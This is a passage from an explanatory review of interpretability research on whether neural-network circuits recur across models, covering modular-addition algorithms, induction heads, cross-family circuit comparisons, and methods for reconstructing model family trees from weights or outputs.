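- **Development:** the circuits appear at similar points in training.
- **Position:** they sit at similar depths.
- **Relations:** they have similar internal structure and connect to similar parts of the model.
- **Configuration:** their weights have something in common, such as their position in the space of possible weights.

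Circuits with the same function can use different algorithms, so a claim that a circuit recurs may mean that two models produce the same output, follow the same algorithm, or use corresponding parts. Small networks that do clock arithmetic show why the distinction matters.

### The Clock and the Pizza

On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because the count starts again after 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this kind of addition with 59 numbers instead of 12. They found two main algorithms among networks that all reached perfect accuracy.

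Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90.

The **Clock** adds the angles. 300 + 90 = 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30, so the answer is 1.

The **Pizza** algorithm averages the two points. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is inside the circle, at 15 degrees from the centre. The midpoint between 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, is in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on this line through the centre, so the network can get the answer from which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint.

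The Pizza fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are different. The formulas for the score of each possible answer *c* show the same weakness:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The Pizza's extra factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. It is 0.97 for 6 and 7, 0.26 for 10 and 3, and zero for 1 and 7.

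This gave Zhong and colleagues a way to tell the algorithms apart. In a network with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight, the score for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the inputs. A standard network with learned attention did not show this dependence. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The Pizza network compensated for its weakness by using several circles with different spacings, which raised its accuracy from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three.

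They also trained networks with attention set at various points between constant and fully learned. As the learned share increased, the networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms. Many used neither, since only 34% of one-layer networks and 6–12% of deeper ones passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles.

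McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. The pair had looked like clear evidence against universal circuits, since a small change in design was enough to change the algorithm. The paper compares the shared algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In their account, each neuron narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network outputs the candidate best supported across the neurons.

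This account predicts that the number of different spacings a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the number of values on the circle. That prediction makes the account testable, which matters because an account this abstract might otherwise fit almost any network. The predicted pattern appeared in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs.

Later in 2025, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues grouped the neurons that contribute to each representation and studied the shape of each group's activity. They found equivalent shapes with constant and learned attention across hundreds of circuits, and concluded that the two designs do not produce different circuits after all.

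The difference in scores that Zhong and colleagues measured matters more for predicting which sums a network is most likely to get wrong than for judging whether a new network adds in a familiar way. Researchers who don't specify which level of description they mean can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a circuit is universal.

### Comparing algorithms without describing them

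Researchers seldom know what algorithm a language model uses for a task. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to test whether two models share an algorithm without working out what it is:

1. Make variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit for the task. The changes should not affect how the model does the task, so every variant should use the original algorithm.
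2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one model's activations into another's.
3. Check whether each model is closer to its own variant or to the other model. If its own variant is always closer, the score is 0. If its own variant is closer only half the time, the measure cannot tell the models apart, and the score is 1.

They first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to check whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four algorithms that sorted the list and two that looked for duplicates by counting, and made 100 networks for each. The sorting networks had an average score of 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with the counting networks.

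Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on completing the sentence about Mary and John. Pairs from the same family averaged 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. This fits an earlier study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). As Sun and Toneva summarise it, Pythia models of every size used a consistent circuit for this task, though larger models needed more components, and the circuit differed from GPT-2's. If the circuit is consistent across sizes, a researcher could study the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and apply the explanation to the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

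However, models from one family may have similar activations for reasons unrelated to this task, such as shared training data, which could also raise their scores. A good control would compare two models from the same family that use different algorithms. The method also requires finding each model's circuit first, since the variants must leave the circuit unchanged.

### Induction heads in different designs

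The induction head, which continues a repeated pattern, is probably the best candidate for a universal circuit. Trott notes that induction circuits appear reliably in many models, at roughly similar points in training and similar relative depths.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), Trott studied previous-token heads, the simpler heads that induction heads depend on. The experiments used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random initializations for each size. At selected points in training, Trott measured how much attention each head paid to the token just before the current one. Models of the same size developed previous-token heads at nearly the same time regardless of initialization. Larger models developed them earlier and faster, and their best heads attended to the previous token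 more consistently. The study measured only attention and didn't test the effect of removing the heads, and all the models came from one family.

Induction heads also appear in other designs, but their number and location vary. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) surveyed the 208 heads across Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. The strongest induction head was in layer 15, and three others that stood out were in layers 4, 17 and 22. Much like GPT-2's, the strongest one did little unusual on general text and seemed to need a repeated pattern to trigger it.

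*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) found that induction heads were much more tightly clustered in a model with multi-head latent attention, which compresses the information used by a layer's heads into one shared vector. All five induction heads it detected were in layer 12, while the previous-token heads were in layers 1 to 5. The paper hypothesizes that sharing a compressed vector makes it more efficient for induction heads to be in the same layer.

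A model can also do the same copying with fewer induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a separate component for copying text. They had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of the same size, but were better at copying random sequences. Ranking these models' copying ability by their number of induction heads would have put them in the wrong order.

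### When heads share keys and values

In standard attention, each head has its own queries and keys, which determine which tokens it attends to, and its own values, which determine what it copies from them. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, each layer has 28 query heads but only 4 sets of keys and values.

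Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that this sharing concentrates circuits in fewer places and could make large models easier to study. The experiment compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use the grouped kind. It removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance on a task had fallen by 80%:

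| Task | Heads removed in Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Heads removed in Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the Mary and John sentence | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | no working circuit, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The difference is large, but the explanation is open to doubt. The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The counts may not be comparable, because disabling one shared set of values in a Qwen model affects six or seven query heads at once. If each of the six removals in Qwen2.5-7B disabled a separate group, they affected 42 heads, more than the 28 in the largest Pythia. The paper's text also gives eight as the number of removals needed to disrupt factual recall in the smallest Qwen model, but its table gives a different number.

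In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head was in the first attention layer for both the Mary and John task and factual recall. These tasks are different, so removing that head may damage the model's ability to process any text. Venkatesh checked that removing a random head from a middle layer was harmless, but a better control would be to remove the critical head and test the model on an unrelated task.

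Gemma-2-2B also uses grouped-query attention, but its induction heads are spread over at least four layers. The Gemma survey did not test how many of those heads the model needs, so it doesn't directly contradict the Qwen result. Still, the spread suggests that sharing keys and values is not enough to put a circuit in one place.

### How much of a circuit two families share

Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, tried to put a number on the similarity between circuits. They traced circuits made of learned features, matched the features between models by correlating their activations, and divided the number of connections the two circuits had in common by the number found in either. A score of 1 would mean identical circuits:

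| Models compared | Modular arithmetic | Factual questions | Working out what a pronoun refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 and Llama | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia and Llama | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Llama-7B and Llama-70B | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The paper's text describes the arithmetic circuits as 52–82% similar across the three families. In its table, however, the arithmetic scores between families are 0.68–0.73, and the 0.82 is for two sizes of Llama.

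The scores are also hard to reconcile with the sizes of the circuits. By this formula, two circuits can't score higher than the number of connections in the smaller one divided by the number in the larger one. For modular arithmetic, the Llama-7B circuit has 3,412 connections and the Llama-70B circuit has 8,923, so their score can't exceed 0.38, but Uddin and colleagues report 0.82. They may have left out unmatched connections or merged some of them, but they don't report doing either. The method also omits attention heads, which matter a great deal for pronouns. The ordering in the table is plausible, with more similarity within a family and on simpler tasks, but the percentages are weak evidence.

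Comparison is harder still when a model has no attention heads. Mamba is a state-space model, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found circuits shared by Mamba and transformers, but its own comparison suggests that the two store facts differently. The researchers disrupted parts of Mamba-130M's activations that vary strongly with the model's updates to the summary. Perplexity on factual prompts, which is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability, rose for all nine kinds of fact, by 46% to 475%. In a similar test on GPT-2 Small, perplexity fell for seven of the nine.

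Mohan and colleagues conclude that Mamba routes its knowledge through relatively few parts. But their procedure selected 668 of 768 parts (87%), so it would be surprising if disrupting them all had little effect. A fairer test would disrupt the same share of each model.

### Separate neurons for language and reasoning

People use partly separate brain networks for language, for formal reasoning such as mathematics, for understanding other people, and for predicting how physical objects behave. Han, Andreas and colleagues (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, 2026) asked whether language models have a similar division. They tested six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks from these four domains.

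Each task used pairs of prompts with a small difference that changes the answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Patching millions of neurons one by one would take too long, so they estimated each neuron's effect:

score = (activation on the first prompt − activation on the second) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

A neuron scores highly only if it both responds to the difference between the prompts and affects the answer. Each task's set is the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either.

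This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For two sets of 2,000 neurons, that is about 460 shared neurons within a domain and about 120 between domains. Two random sets of this size would share only about two neurons, so the domains are not completely separate.

Han and colleagues also set one task's top neurons to their values from the altered prompt while the model did another task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 when they did not. Language was the most distinct domain, with a drop of 20.4 points on other language tasks and less than half a point elsewhere. The evidence was weakest for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 outside it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

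The size of these drops depends on the method, because values from the altered prompt push the model towards the wrong answer. When the researchers instead set the neurons to zero in Qwen2.5-32B, the pattern was the same, but the average drops within domains were only 1.5 to 8.5 points. The separation between domains also appears mostly among the most influential neurons. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between them for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%.

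In each of the six models, Han and colleagues ranked every pair of tasks by how many neurons the two tasks shared. The rankings agreed closely, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.70, where 1 would mean the same order in every model. This is good evidence that the division of labour recurs, though the comparison doesn't test whether individual neurons match across models.

GPT-2 Small served as a check on whether the tasks grouped together only because they used similar words. It got both prompts in a pair right 77% of the time on language tasks, but only 3–9% on the reasoning tasks, where chance was 25%. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning, so shared vocabulary alone probably doesn't explain the grouping in the larger models.

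Shared prompt formats might explain part of this grouping. Seven of the nine physics tasks use the same template, with two worked examples before the question, and a small model that can't follow the template wouldn't group tasks by it. Testing the same physics questions in several formats would help settle this.

GPT-2's failure on formal reasoning also makes the arithmetic circuits of Uddin and colleagues harder to interpret. They judged a circuit by how much of the full model's accuracy it preserved, and a circuit can score well on that measure even when the full model's accuracy is very low.

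The resemblance to the brain is looser than the agreement between models. Many of these tasks haven't been tested in brain scans, so Han and colleagues assigned them to domains partly from general knowledge of each brain network. They suggest that using separate neurons for different computations keeps those computations from interfering with each other. Separation might also save energy in the brain, but language models aren't penalised in training for using more neurons, so saving energy can't be the only reason for the division.

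### A "connectome" of features

A connectome is a map of the connections in a brain. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin made a similar map for two small Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They used transcoders to extract 16,384 features from each MLP layer and linked features that fired together over a million tokens of text.

Deng and Jin report that the networks resembled the brain's cortex in four ways, with measurements close to those for the cortex. The networks had small-world structure, in which most links are local but a few steps connect almost any two nodes. They also had distinct communities, a few hubs with very many links, and a mismatch between structure and function.

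Small-world structure is weaker evidence of a shared design than it may seem, because power grids and social networks can have it too. The links join features that fire at the same time, whether or not they affect each other, so they are a different kind of connection from the wiring of a brain. The transcoders may also have influenced the result, since they force each token to activate only a few features. Running the same analysis on a model with random weights would show how much of the structure comes from training.

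### The same function in different layers

Several studies suggest a rough order of processing from the first layer to the last. Zhang and colleagues compared 12 tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M and found that early attention heads contributed to most of them, while some parts of the late layers were used only by groups of related tasks. Han and colleagues studied six larger models and found that neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the middle and later layers. Only language neurons were also common in the early layers.

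In models that know several human languages, the middle layers may work in much the same way for every language and handle most of the processing that does not depend on the language of the prompt. Wilam cites earlier research in which neurons specific to one language were concentrated in the first and last layers, and in which models reused the same circuits for grammar that languages share.

Wilam tested something similar with 58 constructs in Python and 57 in Rust, using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. For each construct, such as a "for" loop, the study ran many prompts that contained it and kept the neurons that were active in all of them. It then removed neurons that also responded to the word "for" in a comment or quoted text, which left those specific to the construct.

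Ranking the constructs by their share of specific neurons gave largely similar orders in the two models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. Both models also reused neurons between the languages for at least six of the seven pairs of equivalent constructs, though DeepSeek reused almost twice as many neurons as Qwen. Some of the similarity probably comes from the programming languages themselves. A keyword like "for" is also an ordinary English word, so in any model fewer of the neurons that respond to it will be specific to loops.

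The share of specific neurons peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek, and each model used roughly the same layers for both languages. For six simple Python keywords, Qwen's circuits had a burst of activity in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek's were nearly empty until layers 10 to 12.

Wilam counted a neuron as active above the same fixed threshold in both models, which could shift the apparent peak if activations grow at different rates from layer to layer. Repeating the measurement with a threshold scaled to each layer would show whether the gap is real.

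A comparison of only two models can't show whether data, design or random starting weights caused a difference between them. Most circuit comparisons have this problem. Sun and Toneva and Venkatesh each studied two families, and Uddin and colleagues studied three. Han and colleagues studied four, the widest sample, but all of those models are standard dense transformers rather than mixture-of-experts models.

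For now, a researcher who finds a circuit in one family can reasonably guess what to look for in another, but not where to find it. Wilam therefore recommends locating the relevant layer again in each new model before probing or editing it. Someone who took a probe for Python loops from layer 18 of Qwen and trained it at layer 18 of DeepSeek could easily conclude that DeepSeek had no such circuit.

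## Comparing many models at once and telling descent from convergence

When biologists find the same trait in two species, they ask whether both inherited it from a common ancestor (homology) or evolved it separately (convergence). Humans and bats inherited the matching bones in their arms and wings from a common ancestor, while birds and insects evolved wings separately. Only convergence suggests that evolution tends to produce a particular solution.

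Researchers who compare models also need to distinguish descent from convergence. If Llama and ten fine-tuned versions of it all contain the same refusal circuit, that is closer to one observation than eleven, because fine-tuning starts from Llama's weights. Evidence for universality has to come from models that learned the circuit separately.

Models can also resemble each other without sharing weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Two unconnected developers may also train on the same web pages. Similarities that arise in these ways are neither inherited in the biologist's sense nor discovered independently.

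Some authors use the terms more loosely. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026) treats the image networks ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 as homologous because they share a design, although neither started from the other's weights.

Fully independent language models may be hard to find. Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues traced the published ancestry of 15 model families by hand in *Model Maps* (2026). They recorded 2,778 dependencies among 1,161 models, datasets and other sources, some of them nine steps back. The developers of OLMo 3 avoided using Llama directly because of its licence, but one of their datasets includes prompts that Llama 3.1 had rewritten. Anthropic found that Claude 4 repeated fabrications by Claude 3, whose outputs the company had accidentally collected from the web.

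### Recovering a family tree from weights

Many developers don't say where their models came from. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that over 60% of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, lacked this information. Their method recovers it from the weights, so it looks inside the models, though it doesn't examine features or circuits. The distance between models *u* and *v*, each with *L* layers, is the average distance between their weights in matching layers:

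distance(u, v) = (1/L) × Σ ‖uₗ − vₗ‖

For models fine-tuned with LoRA, they instead compute the rank of the difference in each layer, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe the change, and take the highest.

Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model is the parent. For that, Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis, which is high when a few weights are far from the average μ:

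kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / (average of (w − μ)²)²

Researchers have found that kurtosis usually rises during general training and falls during specialised fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned model should have lower kurtosis than its parent.

Suppose a researcher has three models and measures these distances (the last column is for a method that uses only outputs):

| Pair | Weight distance | Output distance |
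|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0.2 |
| B and C | 3 | 0.3 |
| A and C | 4 | 0.4 |

The two shortest weight distances link A to B and B to C. If A has the highest kurtosis and C the lowest, the tree is A → B → C. If the distances are the same but B has the highest kurtosis, B is the parent of both A and C.

For larger collections, the method adds a penalty to the distance of any link that runs from lower to higher kurtosis, then searches for the directed tree with the lowest total. The penalty is 30% of the average distance, or 0.9 here. In the first case, A → B → C totals 2 + 3 = 5, while making B the parent of both A and C totals 2.9 + 3 = 5.9.

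Horwitz and colleagues tested this on more than 500 models, mostly image classifiers they had fine-tuned themselves. They counted a link as correct only if its direction was also right. Accuracy was 94% for ordinary fine-tuning and 96–100% for LoRA, but 83% for a collection that mixed the two. On five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the method got one link wrong.

Models that start from different random weights don't end up with closely matching weights, even when they're trained on the same data, so close weights are strong evidence of descent. But the method would miss a model distilled into new random weights, and it doesn't yet handle models made by merging two parents. It also requires knowing whether each model's training was general or specialised.

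*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes combining such trees into a "Model Atlas". Each node would be a model and each directed edge a change to its weights, with a record of the data used. Someone could then follow the edges back to find the data used to train a model's ancestors.

### Trees built from outputs

When the weights are unavailable, researchers can compare what models write. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) borrowed their method from population genetics, treating prompts as genes and the models' continuations as gene variants. They cut off lines from mathematics or code datasets partway through and had each model continue them. They settled on 128 prompts with 32 samples each, and compared only the first four characters of each continuation when models split text into different tokens.

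If P₁ and P₂ are the shares of each continuation in the two models' samples, then:

S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²)

D = −log S

The sums cover every prompt and continuation. Suppose there is only one prompt. The first model continues it with "like" half the time and "love" the other half, while the second always continues it with "like". S is then 0.5 / √(0.5 × 1) = 0.71, so the distance D is about 0.35.

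An algorithm called neighbour joining turns the distances into a tree. It repeatedly joins two models that are close to each other relative to their distances from the rest. With only three models there is one junction, and the length of A's branch is:

A's branch = (AB + AC − BC) / 2

For the output distances in the table, this gives A's branch a length of (0.2 + 0.4 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.15. B's branch is 0.05 and C's is 0.25, and the lengths of any two branches add up to the distance between those models. B may be the ancestor because its branch is short, but the algorithm still draws it at the end of a branch, because biologists usually apply the algorithm to species whose ancestors are extinct. The tree also has no direction, so A → B → C and C → B → A look the same.

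Yax and colleagues checked the method on five descendants of Mistral 7B whose ancestry their developers had disclosed. With mathematics prompts, the inferred tree matched the true one. With code prompts, it had the right structure but the wrong root.

They then compared 111 open models and 45 closed ones. Most Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models grouped by family, but OPT, Pythia and one Falcon model were mixed together, though none of these is the parent of the others. They probably looked related because they had all trained on versions of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

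### A map of a thousand models

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (Oyama and colleagues, 2025) also compares models using only their outputs, but it needs the probabilities each model assigns to given text, which many commercial services don't provide. Oyama and colleagues took 10,000 passages of up to 1,024 bytes from the Pile, a public training dataset, and calculated the logarithm of each passage's probability under 1,018 models. This gave each model a list of 10,000 numbers.

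They subtract each model's average from its own list, then each passage's average across all the models. If **q** is the resulting list and *N* the number of passages, then:

‖**q**ᵢ − **q**ⱼ‖² / N ≈ 2 × KL(i, j)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the models' probabilities for text differ. The approximation assumes that both models are close to the true distribution of the passages.

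Subtracting the averages removes differences in overall ability. If one model scores three passages at −100, −200 and −300, and another scores them at −110, −210 and −310, both lists become 100, 0 and −100, so the distance between the models is zero. However, the published two-dimensional map uses the original lists, so models can also be close on it because they predict text about equally well. t-SNE, a program designed to keep neighbouring models together, draws the map.

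Oyama and colleagues checked the results against model names and types, which is a weaker test than recovering a known tree. Nine of the ten nearest neighbours of Llama 3 8B had "Llama 3" in their names. But the ten nearest neighbours of CodeGemma 2B, Google's programming model, were all programming models from other developers. The nearest of them was more than seven times as far from CodeGemma 2B as the tenth neighbour of Llama 3 8B was from that model. A researcher who looks only at which models are neighbours, and not at the distances, can therefore mistake a shared speciality for ancestry.

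### Newer methods

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compare the meanings of models' answers. They give each model 600 prompts, convert its answers to vectors with a text-embedding model, and compress these vectors into one short list of numbers. They then use neighbour joining to build a tree from the distances between the lists. The method distinguished documented relatives from randomly chosen pairs with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.79 for PhyloLM. This test is fairly easy, because most random pairs probably come from different families, and it doesn't require identifying the parent.

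Finding the parent from outputs is harder. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, use the fact that fine-tuning makes its training examples more probable, and that the model's descendants inherit some of this increase. For each ordered pair of models, they measure how the average log-probability changes on examples from each task:

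score = largest rise − the greater of (second-largest rise, largest fall)

From parent to child, only one task should improve, so changes of 0.5, 0 and 0 give a score of 0.5. From grandparent to grandchild, two tasks should improve, so changes of 0.5, 0.4 and 0 give a score of 0.1. In the wrong direction, from child to parent, the changes are 0, 0 and −0.5, which give a score of −0.5. The method, TRACE-Edge, then finds the tree with the highest total score.

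On 25 small trees of Llama and Qwen models, the output-based method identified the right parent 74% of the time using the actual training examples, but only 56% of the time using similar examples. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time in most of these trees. Comparing weights found every parent–child link but didn't show which model was the parent. The output-based method also assumes that the researcher knows the original model and all the fine-tuning tasks, so outputs are still a poor substitute for weights.

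### When shared data looks like ancestry

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, measured how similar models become when they share data but not weights. They gave 32 models 250 prompts and used each model's output layer to convert its activations near the end of the network into the 20 most likely next tokens. Their score is the number of tokens that appear in both models' lists divided by the number that appear in either. They also subtracted the overlap between answers to different prompts, since two models may favour the same common words whatever the question:

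| Relationship | Pairs | Overlap | Corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned from a known base model | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No known connection | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

An overlap of 0.48 means two lists of 20 share about 13 tokens, while 0.22 means they share about seven. Models that share only data can therefore look at least as similar as a model and its fine-tuned version. But the top two rows each include only three pairs. The fine-tuned models in the second row are also DeepSeek's reasoning models, which had extensive further training. Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-following version scored 0.81, so inherited weights can leave a much stronger resemblance.

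The effect of shared data also appeared across different designs. RWKV, a recurrent network, had a corrected overlap of 0.43 with the Pythia models, which were also trained on the Pile. Cerebras-GPT, which comes from another organisation and uses a different tokenizer, scored 0.35. Unrelated models scored 0.15 on this version of the test, which used the final outputs.

Much of the early resemblance between these models probably comes from the statistics of the text rather than from having learned the same facts. Two Pythia models already had a corrected overlap of 0.25 after 0.7% of their training, when the right answer was among their top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual questions.

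### Designs that could isolate convergence

Measuring similarity more precisely, whether with CKA or by comparing circuits, doesn't reveal its cause. Researchers have to choose or train models that differ in known ways:

| What differs | What could still explain a match | What researchers have found |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | Shared data and design | Previous-token heads develop at nearly the same time, but few neurons match closely |
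| Architecture | Shared data | RWKV and Pythia produce similar lists of likely tokens |
| Training data | Shared design, or overlap between the datasets | Vision networks trained on different photographs can use each other's early layers |
| Data type and architecture | Common structure in the world, or datasets that cover the same subjects | Image and language models share a few nearest neighbours |

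Trott's nine versions of each Pythia size are useful because they differ only in their starting weights, so their similarities can't come from descent. But they share training data, so the matching timing of the heads may be specific to the Pile or to Pythia's training method.

Changing the architecture is a stronger test. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* cites a 2021 study in which convolutional networks and vision transformers had different features in their early layers but similar ones in their later layers. The article treats this as convergence, but the similarity could come from the training data if both networks learned from the same photographs.

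Language models trained on separate data would provide the missing test, but developers tend to use the same sources. Hong and colleagues repeatedly found Wikipedia, Common Crawl and GitHub in their maps. The TokenPrint study compared Pythia models trained on the Pile in different orders and found almost no change in similarity, but the training data was still the same.

A better experiment would divide a large collection of documents by source, remove copies that appear in both halves, and train several architectures on each half from different starting weights. If models trained on different halves shared a circuit as often as models trained on the same half, shared documents could not explain it. The halves would still have grammar and many facts in common, but the universality hypothesis predicts that models converge because of such common structure.

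### Why open models may not represent closed ones

A sample of 1,000 open models contains far fewer than 1,000 independent cases. Oyama and colleagues chose mostly popular models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, from a leaderboard that closed in June 2024. Of their 1,018 models, 292 used the same tokenizer as Llama 2 7B, and many were probably its descendants.

A prediction method can look more accurate than it is when its training set includes close relatives of the test models. Oyama and colleagues predicted six benchmark scores from a model's position with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, but they acknowledge that their training set may have included such relatives. Yax and colleagues excluded the whole family they were predicting from the training set, and their correlations on the same six benchmarks averaged 0.68. The two studies also used different methods and samples, so relatives may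 explain only part of the gap. A researcher testing universality could guard against a similar problem by counting each family once.

Closed models may also differ from open ones in size, data and design, and outsiders usually can't check. Hong and colleagues could trace 681 models, datasets and other sources for OLMo 3 but only 38 for GPT-4. Many open models were trained on text generated by closed ones, which could make their outputs similar without giving them the same circuits.

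Even the outputs are hard to compare fairly. Chat services add hidden text to a user's prompt, so Yax and colleagues could give only 14 of their 45 closed models exactly the same prompts as the open ones. A service may also send requests to different models or use a second model to check the answers, so its outputs may not come from a single network. Researchers at the companies can examine the networks directly, but they mostly publish on their own models. Comparing the internals of closed models from different developers would require those developers to share access.
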